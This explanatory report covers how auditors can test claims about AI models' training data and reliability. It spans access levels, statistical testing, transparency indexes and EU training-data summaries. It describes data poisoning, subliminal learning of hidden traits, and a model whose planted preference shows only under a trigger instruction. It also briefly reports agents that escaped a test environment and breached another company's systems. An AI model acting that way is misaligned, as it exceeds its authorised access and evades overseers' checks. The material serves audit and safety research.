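# Opaque Training Data and Unreliable Behaviour in AI Systems, and How Auditors Can Test for Them

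## What an auditor of an AI system checks, and with what access

An auditor of an AI system systematically compares a claim about the system with evidence and reports the result to others. The claim may come from the developer's advertising, a contract, a law or an industry standard. The auditor may be a regulator, a journalist, a firm that the developer hires or a unit inside the developer's own company. However, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests calling a check by the product's own team an "evaluation", since it lacks independence. Diakopoulos also notes that an audit does not by itself hold anyone to account, because other people have to act on the information it produces.

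Outsiders struggle to check developers' claims about a model's training data and reliability, partly because of how such models are made.

### How developers train a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, so an auditor can't conclude much from one successful trial.

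The model computes the probabilities in a long calculation, and the result depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the model. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of real text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It then repeats this with the next stretch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

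Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It is followed by smaller stages called fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. "Training data" covers the records from every stage, including both the web pages used in pre-training and a few thousand sample dialogues used in fine-tuning.

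Training produces a file of weights. The file contains no index of documents, so nobody can look up in it whether a particular letter was in the training data. The developer then builds a system around the model, with instructions, filters and tools. If the model carries out tasks by using tools such as databases, browsers or code, the system is an agent.

### Data, process and behaviour

A fact about a system is opaque to a person who cannot find it out. It helps to distinguish between opaque data, an opaque training process and opaque behaviour, because revealing one does not reveal the others.

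Data is opaque when the developer keeps the list of training documents private, which is common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent, but says that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

The training process consists of choices, such as what to filter out and what to reward. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 ranked posts with a formula that gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider who had seen the formula earlier could at least have asked about it.

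Behaviour means what the system will do, including on inputs nobody has tried yet. It is partly opaque even to the developer, who has every weight but cannot tell from billions of numbers how the system will handle an unusual request. Knowing the training data is not enough to predict behaviour either because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can yield models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the other choices developers make.

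Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. An agent can have a good average success rate and still be unreliable, for example if it approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday.

### A refund agent and its supplier's three claims

Suppose a retailer buys an agent to handle refunds. (Retailer and supplier are fictitious.) The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order in a database, applies the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. The supplier makes three claims in writing:

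- Claim A: neither the retailer's past customer conversations nor any question from the benchmark in the supplier's advertising was in the training data. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing models.)
- Claim B: the agent handles 90% of requests correctly.
- Claim C: the model in service is the model that the supplier tested.

Each of these matters to the retailer. Its old conversations contain customers' personal details. If the model trained on the benchmark's questions, its advertised score may reflect memory more than skill. And if the supplier has replaced the model since it was tested, the test result does not measure the new model.

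As written, though, the claims are too vague to audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a claim about robustness to name the object under assessment, the conditions, and the criterion for acceptable performance. Claim B gives a figure of 90% but doesn't specify which requests it covers or who decides what counts as correct. The US standards institute NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and the two can differ noticeably. Before any testing, the retailer and supplier would therefore have to agree on a claim such as "For at least 90% of the requests that customers send in an ordinary month, the agent reaches the decision and the amount that the written refund policy prescribes."

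Owotogbe and colleagues also distinguish testing from auditing. A tester observes how the system behaves under particular conditions, while an auditor must also judge whether those observations are enough to support the claim and state the limits of that judgement. How much the auditor can observe depends on access.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual vocabulary comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

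With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor can, for example, submit several hundred refund requests to a system that handles them and count the mistakes, but cannot show that a certain failure never happens. The auditor sees a failure only if a test input triggers it, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

White-box access also gives the auditor the model's weights and internal calculations. The auditor can then compute how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use software to follow those effects towards inputs that make the system fail. This is much more efficient than guessing. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, began as calculations on an openly available model. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model to see whether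 abilities that the developer suppressed come back. They still cannot inspect the training data or learn why the developer made its choices, because the weights contain neither.

Outside-the-box access is access to the evidence surrounding a system: its training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results and staff. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. For claim A, an auditor with this access could search the supplier's files for the retailer's conversations, but the files do not show how the finished agent behaves.

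Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but sources define it differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each token. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical grey-box investigator as a company that deploys another firm's model and has the logs, the instructions in force and the record of the agent's tool calls, but not the weights or training data. The retailer is in this position, which Casper and colleagues would class as black-box access plus some outside-the-box evidence.

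### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that a demanding audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets auditors query the system. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get, and agree that broader access allows deeper audits. They favour starting with black-box access because auditors can then test the system that people will use, whereas the same data, code or architecture could belong to many different systems. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen.

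One of their arguments is weaker. They write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, unlike the answers of, say, a human hiring panel that knows it is being observed. This assumes that the developer passes the auditor's question to the real model and returns the real answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined what happens when a developer does not. They trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and simulated a developer who, for some queries, reports the model's answer to a different input. They then tested how well a second network could tell honest reports from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When the network was given only the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. With the raw score behind each answer and the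 model's internal layers, it scored roughly 0.7 on average. The extra access made detection possible, but many false reports still went undetected.

The study's other two tasks gave different results. When the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people, more queries and a larger analysing network helped considerably, but internal access hardly helped. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs. When the task was to detect lies by Llama 3.3 70B and three other language models, access to one internal layer helped more than a large increase in data. The detector scored 0.92 with that layer and 100 transcripts, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but not the layer, and 0.98 with the layer and 3,000 transcripts. These scores were for the kind of lie on which the researchers had trained the detector. On new kinds of lies,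 the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

The first two experiments used toy models with five input numbers, so the exact exchange rates will not carry over to a commercial agent. But the access an auditor needs probably still depends on the claim. Claim B is about outputs, so queries can test much of it. Claim A is about documents, which an auditor can check directly with outside-the-box access. Claim C is about the link between two models, and an auditor who only sends queries has to trust the supplier about which model answers them.

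In practice, the developer usually decides how much access an auditor gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box queries and granted at the developer's discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. To define it, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

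Developers may restrict an auditor's access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions fixed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public. Developers have real secrets to protect, but Casper and colleagues argue that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors routinely handle such material under confidentiality agreements or on the owner's premises.

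### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test to decide whether the available evidence is enough. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the evidence would be very surprising if the presumption were true.

To test claim B, the auditor presumes that the supplier is right and the agent's true success rate is at least 90%. The auditor draws 100 requests at random, and the agent gets 84 right. If the true rate were exactly 90%, a result that bad or worse would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This figure, the p-value, measures how badly the result fits the presumption, not the probability that the supplier is telling the truth. Many auditors reject the presumption when the p-value is below 5%, which here means 84 or fewer correct answers.

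This rule can reject a supplier's true claim (a false positive) or pass a false one (a false negative). The 5% threshold keeps the risk of a false positive low. But if the agent's true rate is 85%, it will still get more than 84 of 100 requests right about 57% of the time, and the audit will miss the shortfall. With 400 requests and the same 5% threshold, the risk of missing it falls to about 9%.

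The choice of presumption also decides who has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes instead that the agent falls short of 90%, the supplier needs at least 96 correct answers out of 100 to overturn that presumption at the same threshold. A score from 85 to 95 overturns neither presumption, so the verdict depends on which one the auditor chose. Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not name the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible, because a small amount of data rarely overturns a presumption. No amount of data can make the presumption itself statistically significant, since a test can only reject it or fail to reject it.

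All these calculations assume that the test requests resemble the real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses the case where they do not. Suppose the agent mishandles every order that a customer paid for partly with a gift card and handles all others correctly. Such orders make up 1 in 1,000 test requests (the share ε) but 1 in 5 real requests in January (δ). The auditor needs ln(20)/ε, or about 3,000, test requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such order. With 400 requests, the chance is 33%.

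In the other 67% of cases, the faulty agent and a faultless one give identical answers to every test request, so no statistical method can tell them apart. Srivastava uses this to show that any estimate of the failure rate in service has, in the worst case, an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where m is the number of test requests and L is the difference in failure rate between the two sorts of order, here 1. For the refund agent, this bound is a little over 3 percentage points, but the actual error can be much larger. An auditor whose test requests include no gift cards will report a failure rate of zero for an agent that fails one customer in five in January.

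The proof assumes that the evaluator cannot sample real use. The retailer can, because it has its own past conversations, in which gift cards come up as often as they do in real use. These conversations make good test cases as long as the supplier has not already trained the model on them, so the test of claim B depends on claim A being true.

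## Why training data and model behaviour are hard to see

To check claim A, the retailer could ask the supplier for a list of everything in the agent's training data. The supplier might refuse to hand over the list, or it might not have a complete one because it built the agent on another company's model and took its sample dialogues from someone else's public collection. The retailer gets no answer either way, but the remedies differ. A contract, a law or a confidential inspection can uncover information the supplier is withholding, but if nobody has the information, somebody has to reconstruct it.

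### What developers know and withhold

Developers generally know which websites they crawled, which archives they licensed and whom they paid to write examples. They keep this private mainly because of concerns about competition, copyright, privacy and security.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their training data secret, since a good mix is expensive to find and competitors could easily copy it. xAI has gone to court to challenge a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A published list of the data would also help authors and publishers who want to sue. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, name copyright litigation as a reason developers don't disclose training data, and note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion.

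Some training data comes from users' own conversations, so a developer that published all its data would expose those people. Google also told the index's researchers that details of its data sources could help attackers "poison" them by planting harmful text where a developer will collect it. This concern is reasonable, since a few hundred harmful documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

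The index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes. The third edition, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

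The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to submit reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The table shows each company's total and the share of indicators it met in the two groups that matter most for claim A. The "acquisition" group has 12 indicators on where the data came from, and the "properties" group has 5 on things such as the data's size and languages.

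| Company | Model | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | 17% | 20% |
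| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% |

Data properties had the lowest average of any group, at 15%, and data acquisition averaged 31%. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although news organisations have reported many licensing deals.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, which Wan and colleagues give as 40 and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives as 41. The drop overstates how much more secretive the companies became, because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, made several old ones stricter and left only 9 unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. The nine companies also in the 2024 edition averaged about 49.

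Still, some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs had reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM. That probably lowered some scores, because the researchers could find only public information about companies that did not take part. The scores are also for models that their makers have since replaced, and a company earns a point for disclosing something whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

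### How good is the case for confidentiality?

Anthropic's explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators was that the information is proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that a competitor could work out the company's methods by combining the exact amount of computing power behind a model with a description of its architecture and a summary of its data, even though each fact may look harmless alone.

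Wan and colleagues reply that common pressures can't explain such large differences between companies. IBM met all 34 indicators on resources, while Midjourney and Mistral met none, so they conclude that much of the secrecy is a choice. IBM shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But IBM puts the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that ask for assurances about data. A company that has spent far more on a model for the general public has more to lose from disclosure and fewer customers who would reward it.

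The case for secrecy is strongest for raw data and exact recipes, which the index mostly doesn't ask for. It asks for the five largest sources of each kind, and the researchers generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company explains this. The case is weakest for the overlap between training data and benchmarks, which none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed. A percentage for each benchmark would reveal neither a source nor a recipe. And most of the arguments against telling the public do not apply to an auditor who inspects the data under a confidentiality agreement, as Casper and colleagues proposed. (Copyright may be an exception, since an auditor's report could itself become evidence in a lawsuit.)

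Some of the companies may have kept quiet about overlap because they never measured it.

### What developers do not know about their own data

No one has read all of a modern pre-training corpus. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 85,000 years to get through the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, counting each token as three quarters of a word. Software can search the files, but somebody has to specify what to look for. If the retailer handed over its old conversations, the supplier could search for exact copies. That search would miss a conversation that someone had translated, summarised or stripped of names, and a match would not show how the copy got there.

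The origin of data often gets lost when people repackage it. Developers rarely collect all their fine-tuning examples themselves. They download datasets from sites such as Hugging Face, and many of those datasets combine older ones. Suppose a contractor uploads some of the retailer's chats as "support dialogues", a second person merges them with twenty other datasets, and a third publishes the merged file under a new name and licence. A supplier who downloads this file can make claim A in good faith and be wrong.

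The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, made the first large attempt to trace such histories. Its 2023 paper of the same name (Mahari, Chen and colleagues) examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Annotators looked for the licence that each dataset's creator had chosen and compared it with the label on the hosting site. Of the Hugging Face labels that the group analysed, 66% put the data in a different category of use from the creator's licence, often a more permissive one. The hosting sites specified no licence for 72% of the datasets. The group cut that share to 30% by going back to papers and original repositories, so most of the missing information could be found, but only with considerable work.

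Later studies followed the data further, into models and the applications built with them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) covered 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that permissive licences are preserved from dataset to model to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence that imposes obligations is preserved less than 7% of the time. Licences written for machine learning, some of which prohibit uses such as surveillance, are kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The same study found that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare any training dataset in their descriptions.

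Datasets labelled with a permissive licence often lack the documents that the licence requires. The common permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and the author's copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets with such labels had no licence text in their files. Of the models built on datasets that did have the proper documents, only 27.59% kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study had both the text and a notice, so the problem seems to be habit rather than anything inherent in the technology. A missing licence file does not show that the data is unlawful or contains private conversations, but an auditor cannot treat the label as proof of origin, because people copy labels carelessly.

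Text written by other models makes the history even harder to trace. A model generated Alpaca, a popular dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models now also filter pre-training text and judge which answers are better. When the supplier traces a sample dialogue to its source, it may find another company's model, whose own training data is private. In the 2025 index, only 7 of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their own depended on.

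### Why the data would not settle the behaviour

Even if the supplier overcame all this and produced a complete and accurate list, an auditor couldn't work out from it how the agent will behave. The weights contain no index of documents, and how much each passage changed them depended on their values at the time, which were the result of all the earlier passages. The direct way to measure what a document contributed is to retrain the model without it, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

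Researchers can instead estimate how much pieces of training data contribute to a behaviour. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on nearly 20,000 lists of random numbers from 0 to 999. They then estimated how far training on each number in the lists pushed the model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite. When they started again from the original model and skipped the numbers that pushed the wrong way, they could change which animal the model named. So researchers can trace a behaviour to pieces of data, at least in a small experiment. However, the influential numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different random start or order of data. An auditor who traced a behaviour in one version of the refund agent might have to start again with the next.

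An auditor cannot always judge training examples one at a time. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set but create a hidden behaviour in another.

### Subliminal learning

An experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 gives evidence that reading the training data is not enough to predict how a model will behave. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls", then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never received the instruction about owls, yet it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal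 learning.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists of numbers and a teacher that had been told to love cats. In their most favourable set-up, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, although a person who inspected the training file would have seen only numbers.

Skills can spread this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words and then answered a set of general instructions. A student fine-tuned on those answers reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, 32.5 percentage points above the original model. A control student fine-tuned on the original model's answers did not improve.

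Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how a student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model can acquire the teacher's preference for owls. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which the researchers measured as the average difference between the activations with that instruction and with a neutral one. The shift makes the teacher favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference for owls. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed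 to the student.

This would also explain the main condition Cloud and colleagues found, that teacher and student must start as the same model. In a different model, the shift that best predicts the numbers may have nothing to do with owls. The letter-counting skill, for instance, did not pass to a student built on another company's model. That student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

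The effect nearly vanishes between unrelated models, but it doesn't reach zero. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same initial weights but were pre-trained on their text in a different order, 47% passed, with a typical gain of 6 points. When both the initial weights and the order differed, 19% passed, with a typical gain below 1 point.

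It also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. Many developers use a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width (the "rank") and α sets the strength of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,000. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that LoRA was the cause. That conclusion has not held up. Feng and colleagues chose the best training speed for each rank separately, and the effect then grew steadily as the rank fell. They also brought it out at high ranks by other means, such as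 a penalty on large changes to the weights, and Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a small model.

The size of these differences matters more for an auditor. When Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists, the one trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, and the one trained with full fine-tuning named it 3% of the time, so nobody could have predicted the behaviour from the data alone.

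The behaviour can also stay hidden during a test. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher while a standard opening instruction was in place. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the test included the same instruction, but 12.9% of the time when it didn't, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. An auditor who tested the student without that instruction would have found little wrong with it.

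These experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences, and the researchers planted the preferences on purpose. They do not show that commercial agents pick up dangerous habits this way. But a developer may well work under similar conditions, using one copy of a model to write examples for another and then fine-tuning with LoRA. If the supplier's sample dialogues came from a copy that was too generous with refunds, deleting every dialogue about refunds might not stop the new agent from learning the same habit. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the training examples and what instructions it had, as well as what the examples contain.

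An auditor can ask the agent to describe its training and explain a decision, but its answers are outputs like any other, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons match the calculation behind the decision. A student model that prefers owls could explain that owls are wise, which is a sensible answer but has nothing to do with the lists of numbers that caused the preference. Similarly, an agent's explanation of a refused refund is, on its own, weak evidence of why it refused. The explanation can still suggest what to test next. For instance, the auditor can change the detail that the agent cited and check whether the decision changes.

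## What developers' documents disclose and how to check them

An auditor investigating a model's training data or reliability usually starts with what the developer has written. For the refund agent, this includes the supplier's product description. The supplier built the agent on another company's model, so the auditor can also read whatever that company has published. These documents take little effort to read, and they put the developer on record with claims that later evidence may contradict. But developers write them about their own products, and most contain little about training data.

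### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that people who make datasets document them much as electronics manufacturers do their components, with a sheet for each part that gives its operating limits. A datasheet explains why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. Some of this information would help with claim A. For example, a datasheet should state whether the data includes confidential material and whether the people in it knew it was being collected. If a contractor uploaded the retailer's chats as "support dialogues", a datasheet filled in honestly would have warned the supplier.

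A model card describes a trained model instead of a dataset. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card gives the model's version, its intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its test results. The researchers wanted developers to report those results separately for different groups and conditions, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people. A card for the refund agent could give separate success rates for orders paid by bank card and orders paid partly by gift card.

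System cards are longer than model cards and cover the whole product, including the instructions, filters and tools around the model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and other large developers have since adopted the format. A system card should identify the version the developer tested, report what the tests found about its abilities and risks, and describe the safeguards. The developer decides which tests to run and which to report.

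Developers have mostly been free to skip these documents or leave parts of them blank. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues, which found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card and that the cards were inconsistent in what they included. Training data often gets the least space. Some companies have published only a paragraph or two about it alongside their other documentation, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

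### The EU's training-data summary, part by part

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the company that puts it on the EU market) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The requirement also covers free and open models. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

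Providers must fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What the provider may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Contact details, the model versions covered, their release dates in the EU, and any existing model that the provider modified | The training data of that existing model |
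| 1.3 Overall data | The kinds of data (such as text or images), the size of each within a broad range, types of content, latest collection date, languages | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the others | The names of smaller datasets |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders, and a general description of other private data | The names of licensors, and of private datasets not publicly known |
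| 2.3 Scraped data | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection period, the types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and all individual pages |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | The amount of data, and customer data for fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose |
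| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether AI models wrote any of the data, and which models | The text itself, and the instructions those models received |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything else, such as examples that paid workers labelled | The names of the workers or contractors |
| 3 Processing | How the provider respected authors' opt-outs and removed illegal content | Business secrets about its filters |

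The size ranges in part 1.3 are very broad. For text, the provider ticks "less than 1 billion tokens", "1 billion to 10 trillion" or "more than 10 trillion", so the amount of training text for two models in the middle range could differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

Part 2.1 defines a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the provider used. If a provider trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, it would not have to name a dataset of 150 billion tokens, which is more than 100 billion words. A million of the retailer's conversations, at 500 tokens each, would be one three-hundredth of that size. The provider could therefore train on a public dataset containing them without naming it.

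Part 2.3 is more informative because a newspaper can look for its own website in the list of domains. The provider may still have scraped a site that isn't listed, since the list omits up to 90% of domains. Small companies may list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

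The refund agent's supplier has to publish a summary only if it changed the underlying model so much that EU rules treat the supplier as the provider of a new one, and the summary would then cover only the data behind those changes. If the supplier had obtained the retailer's conversations from a third party, a general description such as "private customer-service text in English" might satisfy the form. No part of the form covers overlap with benchmarks. The summary was designed mainly to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright, and the Commission kept it less detailed than a list of works to protect trade secrets. A summary can help an auditor decide where to look, but even a complete and accurate one would probably not settle claim A.

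### How good the published summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the form into 242 questions, which they call metrics. These include 54 on general information, 46 on scraped data, 14 on user data and 30 on the document itself, such as how easy it is to find. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Four of them (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) make up the transparency grade. The other two, accessibility and comprehension, make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information.

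An evaluator scores each metric 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient or missing one, then multiplies the score by a weight for the metric's importance. The weighted scores are averaged by dimension and section, then across the eight sections, and converted to a letter grade from A+ to F.

In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries and found four. They also graded a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the form but was not labelled a public summary. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores.

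The document for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. It got 87% for the transparency of the document itself, which covers layout and similar matters, but 0% on both scraped data and user data. When asked whether public data was used in training, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

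Many more companies published summaries around the start of enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 on 7 August. By early December, the group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80. The group had graded 64 and was still evaluating the other 16. It also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, need a summary but have none that it could find.

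The newer summaries from the largest American developers got much lower grades than those from small open projects:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
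| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |

All of OpenAI's graded summaries have the same two grades, as do both of Google's. The small projects show that a developer can fill in the form well without a large legal department. But their task is easier if they train mostly on public datasets, which they can name without revealing a private deal or a commercial recipe.

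A company that is generally transparent may still not have published this summary. IBM scored highest in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the group could not find summaries for its Granite 4.1 and 4.2 models. Some of the 46 missing summaries may exist, because providers publish them in different places and formats. Maynard, a blogger who collected several, found PDFs on company websites, a text file in a model's repository and, for SmolLM3, an interactive page whose contents he had to extract from the source code.

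A high grade does not show that a summary is true, because the evaluators read the documents without access to the training data. Even when grading "correctness", they could not establish whether a provider left out the data it says it left out. Maynard points out that, in the system as a whole, nobody outside the company confirms that a "no" about scraped or user data is accurate.

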